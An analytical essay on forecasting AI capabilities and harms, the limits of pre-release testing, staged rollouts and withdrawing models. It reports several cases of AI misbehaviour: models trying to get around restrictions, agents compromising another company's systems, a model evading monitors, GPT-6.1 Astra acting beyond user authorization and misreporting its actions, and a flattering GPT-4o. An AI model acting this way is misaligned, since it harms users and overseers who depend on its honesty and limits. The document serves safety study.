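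The longest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that actually occurred:

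| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These forecasters expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did, so they were not simply cautious about technology.

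Some AI forecasts have done better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts in its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster checked ten predictions from January against the state of AI in August. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the predictions, though no AI was close to organizing a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, the forecaster concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, but an error of that size is small enough to plan around.

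Many of these errors are in the same direction, so a developer could correct for them by assuming that progress will be faster than experts say. It could also ignore the experts and extend the recent trend, a method that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat. But the trend can change too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models substantially exceeded that trend, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9.

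### Tests that stopped too early

A developer about to release a model can test it rather than rely on forecasts of its capabilities. But tests can also be wrong, often because the tester restricts the model too much.

Testers usually limit the number of tokens (small pieces of text) a model may read and write during a task, which limits how long it can work. Older models gained little from a higher limit because they soon got stuck, but newer ones can recover from mistakes and keep going. In *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI raised the limit on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, and the estimated 80% time horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The models themselves hadn't changed, so anyone who relied on the lower limit would have underestimated their time horizon by a factor of about seven.

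The higher limit also made progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper for models from the past year. One exercise, a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

This kind of error is cheap to reduce. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average run with up to 50 million tokens cost around $10, although a full evaluation needs many runs. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a danger threshold. It therefore recommends that testers look for the ceiling of a model's ability instead of a point estimate at a fixed token limit. On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped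 improving within its usual token limit.

Even a generous test needs tasks that are hard enough. METR has only about 230 tasks, and none would take a person more than 30 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty as often a factor of 2 in both directions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, so the best models are the hardest to measure.

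Tests of behavior have failed in a different way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Mythos Preview. In *Section 4a* of the online summary, hugobowne reports that an early assessment with about a dozen parallel lines of investigation found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. But it missed the most worrying behavior, which appeared only during later monitored internal use. This monitoring found that the model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. At that rate, a test of 1,000 responses would have less than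 a 10% chance of containing even one attempt.

These cases show that an assessment missed something, but not by what factor it was wrong. To measure that, the developer would have had to record an expected rate of misbehavior before release and compare it with the actual rate. OpenAI has started to do something like this. For GPT-5.4, its researchers recorded their predictions before they saw any data from real use. According to gentic.news, the method predicted trends in errors correctly 92% of the time across four models. Knowing whether an error will become more common is less useful than knowing its rate, but several years of these predictions would give OpenAI a real track record for common kinds of misbehavior.

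### Forecasts of harm

A model can do very well on tests and still give criminals little practical help. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, studied this in a 2025 randomized trial. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use several AI models, some without their biological safeguards.

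The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the group with AI to complete all three tasks. Only 5.2% did (about four people), compared with 6.6% of the group without it (about five people), and the difference was not statistically significant. Virologists, who knew most about the work, had the worst median forecast at 40%, while superforecasters had the best at 16%.

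Forecasters underestimated AI on a written virology test, then overestimated by a factor of five how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Superforecasters were less accurate than the experts about AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament but more accurate about the laboratory study, so a regulator that chose its advisers by their tournament results would have chosen the less accurate group for the laboratory study. Newer models may help beginners more than those of mid-2025 did, and the forecasters expected a gradual increase.

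The trial measured a step toward harm, not harm itself. The researchers also asked forecasters for the probability that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After the forecasters learned the trial's results, the median fell only to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 30 left their forecast unchanged.

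The 0.3% is hard to reconcile with the earlier biorisk study, in which the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3% as a baseline but at 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI had met that condition before the second survey began, yet the second group still gave a baseline of 0.3%. The two groups contained different people and answered slightly different questions, and some may have thought the virology test was a poor guide to real danger. People may also find it hard to keep very small probabilities consistent.

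Nobody can say which figure was better. The chance of a decade without such an outbreak is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten years without one would therefore be very weak evidence about which group was right, and AI would have changed greatly in the meantime.

A good record on other questions doesn't solve this problem. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks.

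Developers therefore have a usable record of errors in estimating capability. These errors are often underestimates, by a factor of up to seven in the AISI tests. A developer can use that record to improve its tests and decide how much error to expect. But it can't assume that a sevenfold error in task length means a sevenfold error in harm, because harm also depends on who wants to cause it and what obstacles they face. There is almost no record for rare and severe harms. The range of 200 to 1 shows how much forecasters disagree, and the true risk could be outside it.

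### The argument for correcting mistakes instead

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this as a recurring problem for people who try to control a technology. He called it the "dilemma of control", and others now call it the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy has adapted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the motor car. An early British royal commission considered dust from untarred roads the car's most serious problem, because dust was the problem its members could see.

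Collingridge doubted that forecasting could become good enough to solve the dilemma. His alternative was to make decisions that people could correct later. Such a decision keeps options open, so that people who discover a mistake can still do something else. It keeps the system controllable, meaning that people can change it quickly and cheaply. It is also insensitive to error, so that a mistake does little damage before someone corrects it. People still have to watch for mistakes so that they can correct them.

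The formula for *k* roughly quantifies some of these criteria. Controllability and watchfulness shorten the correction time. Insensitivity to error is close to robustness in info-gap theory, and a developer can increase it by limiting the number of sessions. The formula doesn't include keeping options open, but a developer can do this by keeping an older model running so that customers can return to it.

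The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky reached a similar view in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which compares anticipation with resilience. Anticipation means trying to predict and prevent dangers, while resilience means building the ability to cope with whatever happens and learn from it. He accepted that anticipation is better when people know which danger is coming and what to do about it, but he thought this was unusual. Most predicted dangers never materialize, and a society that spends its resources on preventing them has less left for the dangers it didn't predict. He also objected to demands that a technology be proved safe before anyone uses it, because people discover much of what makes a technology safe by trying it.

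That argument assumes that people survive the trials and are still able to learn from them. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but not for a model that might help someone start a pandemic. Resilience can still help in a pandemic, since a country with good vaccines and disease monitoring would suffer less from any outbreak. But most of that protection takes years to build, and an AI developer can't supply it alone.

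*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, considers three ways to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI. The first is to use the frequency of similar past events, but no past event is similar enough. The second is to calculate the risk from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroids, but AI has no such theory. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should not treat as a measurement.

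They also argue that nobody can tell who is good at forecasting very rare events, because large errors about small probabilities barely affect the usual scores. The most common one, the Brier score, uses the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives 1% to events with a true probability of 0.01% is off by a factor of 100, but on average scores only about 0.0001 worse than a perfect forecaster. Someone who gives 60% to a fair coin toss scores 0.01 worse on average, about 100 times as much.

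In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help under many views of the future. They favor resilience, including stronger defenses outside the AI model and better information about how AI fails in practice. They don't reject forecasting altogether, and Narayanan is one of the researchers behind the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Their objection to forecasting is strongest for extinction and other unprecedented events, and much weaker for questions such as how often a model deletes files by mistake.

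### The case for estimating anyway

Defenders of risk estimation have a good answer to much of this criticism. One part of it is accountability, since an explicit threshold gives outsiders something to check. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define limits for intolerable risk and agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A general promise to notice problems and fix them quickly is harder to check, because it isn't tested until something goes wrong.

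A risk estimate can be useful even when it is wrong, because other people can find its weak point. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported that conclusion. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage risk report, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly. METR could make these judgments because Anthropic had stated its conclusions and given its reasons.

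Defenders can also say that good estimates already allow for error. Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds with adequate safety margins, and prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting for better data. Statisticians can calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest rate reasonably consistent with the data. In the laboratory trial, the 95% interval for the group with AI extends to about 13%, which is more than twice the observed 5.2% but still excludes the forecast of 27%. A regulator could compare the upper bound with its limit and get a cautious answer without any theory of correctability.

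If a developer observes *n* independent sessions and no harm occurs, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/*n*, because at any higher rate it would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no harm.

In the hypothetical release from the previous section, 100,000 sessions without a break-in would give an upper bound of one break-in in about 33,000 sessions, which is 3,000 times the developer's best estimate. At that rate, the full release would cause about 6,000 break-ins before the developer withdrew the model, but people could bear only 20. A developer who relied on the upper bound would therefore have to stop the release or limit it to about 670,000 sessions over the four days.

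The bound protects only against bad luck in the sample, not against a test that measures the wrong thing. If testers stop a model at 2.5 million tokens, more runs won't help, just as more data didn't help the overoptimistic evaluator in Lonkar's simulation. A developer can add a margin for such errors, but needs a record of past errors to know how large to make it.

The defenders' best argument is that correctability needs estimates too. Nobody can choose *B*, the bearable harm, without some idea of which harms are possible and how bad they would be. Anyone who calls a decision insensitive to error is also predicting what would happen if it went wrong. A developer can't prepare equally for every danger, so it has to decide which ones come first.

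Rough probabilities can help show how much a protection would reduce risk. In the biorisk study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had to defend their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders. Both figures may be badly wrong, but if they are too high by the same factor, the protections would still remove about two-thirds of the risk. If the errors differ much, the comparison may be wrong too.

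Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A company would first decide what probability and severity of harm are acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and then base its decisions mainly on those thresholds. This makes sense given the record, since daily decisions would depend on capability, which people can measure. But the link between capability and harm is still a guess, and the laboratory trial shows how far off such a guess can be.

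### How the two approaches fit together

Dividing the upper bound by the best estimate gives the largest error that the developer considers plausible, and the release passes if that error is no larger than *k*.

In the invented release, the best estimate is one break-in per 100 million sessions and *k* is 10. If the developer has good evidence that the rate is at most one in 20 million, the plausible error is a factor of 5 and the release passes. If the evidence only rules out rates above one in 5 million, the plausible error is a factor of 20 and the release fails. The developer could then improve its evidence, or it could limit access to 5% of users, which raises *k* to 200.

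The choice between improving the estimate and limiting access depends on the harm. For capabilities and common failures, improving the estimate is often cheaper, since a longer test run may cost only a few dollars. For rare misuse, the developer might spend years on the estimate and still be unsure within a factor of 100, while limiting access would protect people immediately. A limited release can also improve the estimate. At 2.5 million sessions a day, 12 days without a break-in would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million, as long as the developer would notice a break-in and the first users resemble later ones.

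Improving the estimate and planning for correction compete for staff and time. They also conflict when people treat one as a reason to neglect the other. A lab may be so confident in its safety case that it never prepares to withdraw the model, or so confident in its monitoring that it stops asking what the model could do. Otherwise the two depend on each other, because a developer needs the estimate to judge which errors are likely and the plan to judge how much error people would survive. Neither helps much with a harm that people could neither bear nor undo. Even a quick correction would come too late, and the developer would have to rely on an estimate that nobody has been able to check.

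## How fast should access widen, and what can each stage reveal?

How quickly a developer should widen access in a staged rollout depends on how much it can learn at each stage. It can learn about common faults within minutes, but a stage that passes without trouble can still prove very little about rare and severe harms.

### Five stages of a release

A new model's first users are usually the developer's own staff, but it can also harm people outside the company. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems during a test.

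After that incident, OpenAI made it harder to start using a new model internally. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block internal use, then a period of restricted use before Astra became widely available to staff as a coding agent. Monitors checked everything the model did with software tools, along with its written reasoning, and paged people who could stop the work. A developer probably sees more at this stage than at any later one, because it can record every action and talk to every user. But its employees have little reason to attack hospitals, so internal use reveals little about misuse.

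At this stage, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

Outside testers come next. For Astra, they included UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. This stage puts few people at risk. Experts who attack a model may find in an afternoon a weakness that ordinary users would hit once in millions of sessions, but they don't learn how often anyone will exploit it. The developer then decides whether their findings are serious enough to stop the release.

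The next stage gives access to selected customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company gave Astra to a limited set of organizations on 3 September. Only a small group of testers had its advanced hacking skills at first, but more defenders of computer systems would get them through a program called Daybreak. The version for other customers would help them find and patch flaws but refuse to write demonstration attacks. Anthropic and Google also reserve their most capable hacking configurations for approved users, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. A developer knows who these customers are and can cut them off quickly, but vetting also excludes the people whose behavior the developer most needs to understand.

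OpenAI planned to give Astra to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", along with developers who build products on its models. Business customers had to switch it on themselves. At this stage the risk reaches people who never chose the model, such as the customers of companies that build on it. Cognition, for example, was adding Astra to its coding agent, Devin, on launch day.

OpenAI's monitors also cover Astra's use of tools outside the company. However, some developers can arrange for OpenAI to keep none of their data, which could make it harder to investigate a harm discovered weeks later. OpenAI is testing a way to strengthen monitoring while protecting customers' privacy.

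The last stage is access for anyone, including free users. The developer knows least about its users at this stage, and someone it bans can often open another account. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra lists no free accounts.

Astra had to pass tests before internal use, and failing them could have kept it from going further. After launch, access widened mostly on a set schedule. A monitor could stop a single task, and OpenAI said it was willing to slow down if its protections proved insufficient. But its announcement did not specify how many incidents would delay the next group of users or how many stopped tasks would halt the rollout. Under Google's error budget, by contrast, everyone knows in advance how many failures will stop releases.

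OpenAI's first well-known staged release was more gradual. In 2019 it released GPT-2, a text-generating model, in four sizes over about nine months, starting with the smallest. Each stage introduced a more capable model, so seeing few problems at one stage was only limited evidence about the next. People could download and keep each version, so OpenAI could not withdraw it.

OpenAI's account of that episode later caused an argument about the burden of proof. In 2025 Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at the company, accused it of "rewriting history". He complained that a new OpenAI post on safety leaned toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Under such a rule, a developer can move to the next stage if the current one produced no reported harm.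 If the developer instead has to show that the next stage is safe, it also needs to know how much a lack of reported harm proves.

### What a quiet stage proves

The upper bound of 3/*n* from the previous section answers this question, and statisticians call it the rule of three. If every session has the same independent chance, *p*, of causing harm, the chance of getting through *n* sessions without any harm is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The bound is the rate at which this chance equals 5%:

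(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

OpenAI compared Astra with an earlier model in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If a type of misbehavior never appeared in 54,000 tasks, it could still occur as often as about once in 18,000. That limit is useful for common faults but provides almost no information about a harm that occurs once in 100 million sessions.

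That was the estimated break-in rate in the hypothetical release. If the developer starts with 5% of users, the release has 2.5 million sessions a day.

| Quiet days at 5% access | Sessions | Rates that the developer can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 million | More than 60 times the estimate |
| 12 | 30 million | More than 10 times the estimate |
| 60 | 150 million | More than twice the estimate |
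| 120 | 300 million | Anything above the estimate |

Full access was survivable only if the estimate was no more than ten times too low. The developer needs 12 quiet days to show that, so two are far too few. Showing that the estimate wasn't too low at all would take four months.

Gathering this evidence can cause harm. To rule out a rate, the developer has to run so many sessions that about three harms would be likely if that rate were the true one. That risk is acceptable here because people could withstand 20 break-ins. It would not be acceptable for a harm that people couldn't withstand even once, because the sessions needed to rule it out could cause the disaster.

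An intermediate stage would save time. With 25% access and a four-day correction time, people could tolerate one break-in per 2.5 million sessions. Three days at 5% access without a break-in would rule out a higher rate, and about two more days at 25% would bring the total to 30 million sessions. The developer could then open the model to everyone after about five days instead of 12.

But the developer can call a day quiet only after reports of that day's break-ins have had time to arrive. If reports take three days, it would have to wait until day six to move to 25% and until about day ten for full access. It would spend more than half of that time waiting for reports, so faster reporting would safely shorten the rollout.

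A single break-in does not have to end the rollout, because 30 million sessions have a 26% chance of producing at least one even if the estimate is exactly right. One break-in raises the upper bound on the break-in rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer would then need 19 days at 5% access to rule out a rate ten times the estimate.

The developer should settle such rules before launch. Suppose it moves to the next stage after 12 days without a break-in, but if there is one in that time, it waits until day 19 and moves on if there hasn't been another. It would then have about a 7.6% chance of approving a model whose break-in rate is ten times the estimate, rather than the intended 5%. The chance would be higher still if it kept extending the stage until the figures looked good.

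### Why even 12 days is optimistic

The rule of three holds only if the developer notices every harm. A company that suffers a break-in may never learn that the attacker used AI, let alone which model. If the developer hears about only one break-in in five, it needs five times as many sessions, which takes 60 days instead of 12.

Harm that a model causes on its own may also be hard to detect. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when instructed to try in tests. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

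Early users also differ from later ones. If vetted customers are a tenth as likely as the general public to attempt a break-in, 12 days without a reported break-in rule out only rates above 100 times the estimate. If the developer also hears about only one break-in in five, that threshold rises to 500 times. Choosing early users at random from everyone who wants access would give better evidence than choosing the most trustworthy applicants, but it would also give some criminals access sooner.

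A criminal who finds a way around a model's safeguards in the first week may wait until more people use the model before exploiting it, because early attacks would help the developer close the gap. The rate of harm could then rise suddenly after an early stage that looked safe, and collecting more data during that stage wouldn't have helped.

The sessions may not be independent either. If one company runs 100,000 almost identical sessions, they provide much less evidence than 100,000 sessions from different people. Thirty million sessions could come mostly from a few hundred large customers.

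As access widens, customers also trust the model with more important work, and more copies of it encounter each other. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, says in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that tests of single agents can't always predict how a group will behave, and that group size can change the result. A stage with few agents may therefore not reveal a problem that appears only with many.

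Staged rollouts are still useful. With 5% access, the invented release handles 3,000 sessions in less than two minutes, so a fault that affects one session in a thousand would almost certainly occur in that time. For rare misuse, an early stage mainly helps by limiting harm, and a developer shouldn't also count on it for evidence.

### Should learning slow adoption down or speed it up?

Economists disagree about whether uncertainty over AI's harms is a reason to adopt it slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue that it is. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might cause a disaster, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities.

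People learn about the danger simply by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, and more sectors adopt the technology as confidence grows. In the version that Acemoglu and Lensman use for their numerical example, a sector should switch once

*Q*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > *μλη* × [*Q*<sub>O</sub> / (*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) + (*D* − 1) × *Q*<sub>N</sub> / (*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>)].

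The left side is the sector's current gain, the new technology's output minus the old one's. On the right, *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is how fast it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The bracket is the value that a sector unable to switch back would lose. It depends on the damage *D*, measured as a multiple of the new technology's output, on the growth rates *g*, and on *ρ*, the rate at which people discount the future.

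In the example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, it would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because the damage also grows faster, while a short delay sacrifices relatively little in the long run.

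These figures depend heavily on the chosen inputs. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, only slightly more than the higher growth rate, so permanent damage counts about seven times as heavily as it does with 2.6% growth. Learning is also very slow. After 20 years without a disaster, people would still see about an 8% chance that one was coming. The example supports the direction of the argument better than it supports any particular timetable.

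*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models learning differently. A regulator chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of possible users who have adopted it, so the harm can't be discovered without some adoption.

Suppose the benefit of full adoption is 1 in each period, the damage is 3 if AI is harmful, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without any learning, the regulator should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 33%. If people learn through use and can stop at any time, the expected payoff from full adoption at a chance of harm *μ* is

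1 − 3*μ* + 0.9 × (1 − *μ*).

The last part is the benefit of continuing if AI proves harmless. The payoff is positive as long as *μ* is below about 49%, so a regulator who expects AI to do more harm than good on average might still adopt it to find out whether it is harmless.

The next table compares the two kinds of learning using the same numbers. For learning over time, research has an assumed 50% chance of revealing the harm before the second period, whether or not anyone uses AI. The figures come directly from the payoffs in Gans' model because some formulas in the January 2024 manuscript contain algebra errors.

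| Chance that AI is harmful | How people learn | Best adoption now, if reversible | Best adoption now, if irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | They don't | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | Over time | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | Through use | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | They don't | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | Over time | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | Through use | 100% | 46% |

The last row gives the strongest case for speed. A regulator who would otherwise reject AI should adopt it everywhere if adoption is reversible, and fairly widely even if it isn't. But if the chance of harm is 30% and adoption is irreversible, the best choice is less than full adoption with either kind of learning. Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that a hopeful regulator should limit adoption when it can't be reversed.

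Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans about whether people have to use AI to learn about its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning doesn't depend on the number of users, partly for simplicity and partly because people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it works well when harm depends on how people respond to AI. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people something or might increase the risks, and they leave both possibilities to later research.

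How fast access to a frontier model should widen depends on the harm. Nobody can predict every way a coding agent might damage a customer's files, but customers will soon notice the damage and can often restore the files, so Gans' argument for speed applies fairly well. UK AISI can measure in a laboratory whether a model can attack a network, and a successful attack may do permanent damage, which favors Acemoglu and Lensman's slower approach. OpenAI's release of Astra fits this division reasonably well, since most paying users were due to get the model within days, while approved users got access to its advanced hacking skills first.

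Rare misuse is a problem for both models. Gans assumes that full adoption reveals any harm by the second period, which is far too optimistic for misuse that happens once in 100 million sessions and often goes unreported. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn as time passes, but a laboratory can't observe what criminals will do with an AI model they don't yet have.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) account for both side effects that appear only when many people use a technology and those that appear only after enough time has passed. They propose that a regulator limit how much a technology may expand in each period and revise the limit as evidence arrives, while leaving the company free to expand more slowly. They prove that this gives society the best worst-case guarantee when the company knows more than the regulator and doesn't bear all the harm.

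This is close to a staged rollout with a maximum size for each step. It suits releases that a developer can't take back, because in the model a technology never shrinks once it has expanded. But the regulator still needs an initial belief about the danger to set the limit.

Delay also carries some risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the danger of operating a model, which builds up month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. By that reasoning, a developer that keeps access at 5% for another month exposes people to the current model for that month. The delay can be worthwhile if the developer uses it to collect evidence or repair faults, but the developer gains much less if it only waits for a scheduled date.

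### The release that OpenAI canceled

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor it had planned to bring to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorized, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model would "push ahead on a task without asking the user for permission".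 It sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe, and it wasn't always honest about what it had done.

The model had also improved in that it was less likely to give up on difficult work. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding this kind of laziness. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected the largest gains in tasks the model handled without human help. An unauthorized action or a false report also does the most damage in those tasks, because nobody is watching each step.

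OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 after finding it worse than its predecessor in two important ways. The decision shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up a release because of fairly ordinary faults, even without evidence that the model could cause a catastrophe.

Such a comparison is useful when nobody can estimate the absolute risk, because the developer only has to know whether the new model behaves worse than one already in use. However, a new model would pass this test if it had the same dangerous flaw as the old one. The comparison also requires a substantial record of the old model's use, and GPT-6 Astra had been available for less than a month.

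The case is weaker evidence of how reliable such decisions are. Baronchelli thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but pointed out that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Because nobody outside OpenAI used the model, nobody can check whether the company prevented serious damage or was too cautious. One cancellation also can't show how many flawed models pass the same tests.

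OpenAI also gave up relatively little with this decision, because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra. A company might find it much harder to stop if a competitor had just overtaken it or its current model was out of date. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre comments but argued that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared might not remove the cause.

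Canceling a release doesn't necessarily end internal exposure. OpenAI planned to investigate the failures and use the same underlying model for further research, according to a summary of the Wall Street Journal report by Davis (2026).

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave it the same "Critical" cybersecurity rating as GPT-6 Astra. This time OpenAI made the model available in ChatGPT's work product, in Codex and to outside developers on the same day, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

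OpenAI may have thought that more than ten weeks of experience with GPT-6 Astra made another phased launch unnecessary. That experience is relevant if the models are similar, but GPT-6.1 had just shown that a successor can behave worse than the model it replaces. OpenAI gave all these customers access at once, so it could not discover a new fault while only a few of them were using the model.

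## Can a released model be withdrawn?

A developer that releases a new model to all its customers at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, has to be able to withdraw it if something goes wrong. Withdrawing a model can mean cutting off access, returning customers to an earlier version, or repairing the damage the model has already done. A developer can often cut off access within minutes, but some of the damage may be permanent.

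### Stopping, restoring and undoing

To stop access to a model, a developer has to control every computer that runs it, and somebody on duty needs the authority to switch it off. This is fairly simple when the model runs only on the developer's own servers, harder when partner companies run copies on theirs, and impossible once the public has downloaded it.

Restoring an earlier version requires more:

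- The developer must still have an earlier version that is safe enough to use.
- It needs enough computing capacity to run that version for everyone.
- Someone must have the authority to order the change.
- The staff must have rehearsed the procedure.
- Customers must be able to switch without breaking their own products.

Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, reports that developers almost never delete the models they retire. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after releasing it, but kept it available to outside developers. OpenAI was therefore still running the model and could probably have restored it to ChatGPT quickly.

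Rolling back a released model may restore a version with worse faults. If OpenAI had rolled GPT-6 Astra back to GPT-5.6 Sol in September, its customers would have had a model that was less capable at hacking but refused far fewer forbidden requests. Rollback works better when the fault is new, as in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering.

Switching off the new model frees its chips for the older one, so computing capacity may be less of a problem than it seems. But if the older model needs twice as much computing per request, the same chips can answer only half as many requests.

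Whether harm can be undone depends mostly on what the model did. A customer with a backup can restore deleted files, and a bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but nobody can make published secrets private again. Lonkar recommends that developers identify irreversible actions before they let an agent take them, and prepare "compensating" actions for other actions, such as a second transaction that cancels the first.

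### Responses short of a shutdown

Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed that developers prepare a range of responses for models that turn out to be dangerous after release:

| What the developer limits | Examples |
|---|---|
| Users | Ban certain accounts, or keep only approved ones |
| Volume | Cap the number of requests per hour |
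| Functions | Filter the model's answers, or stop customers from training it further |
| Uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or block tools such as web browsing |
| Everything | Remove the model from the market, cut its power or destroy it |

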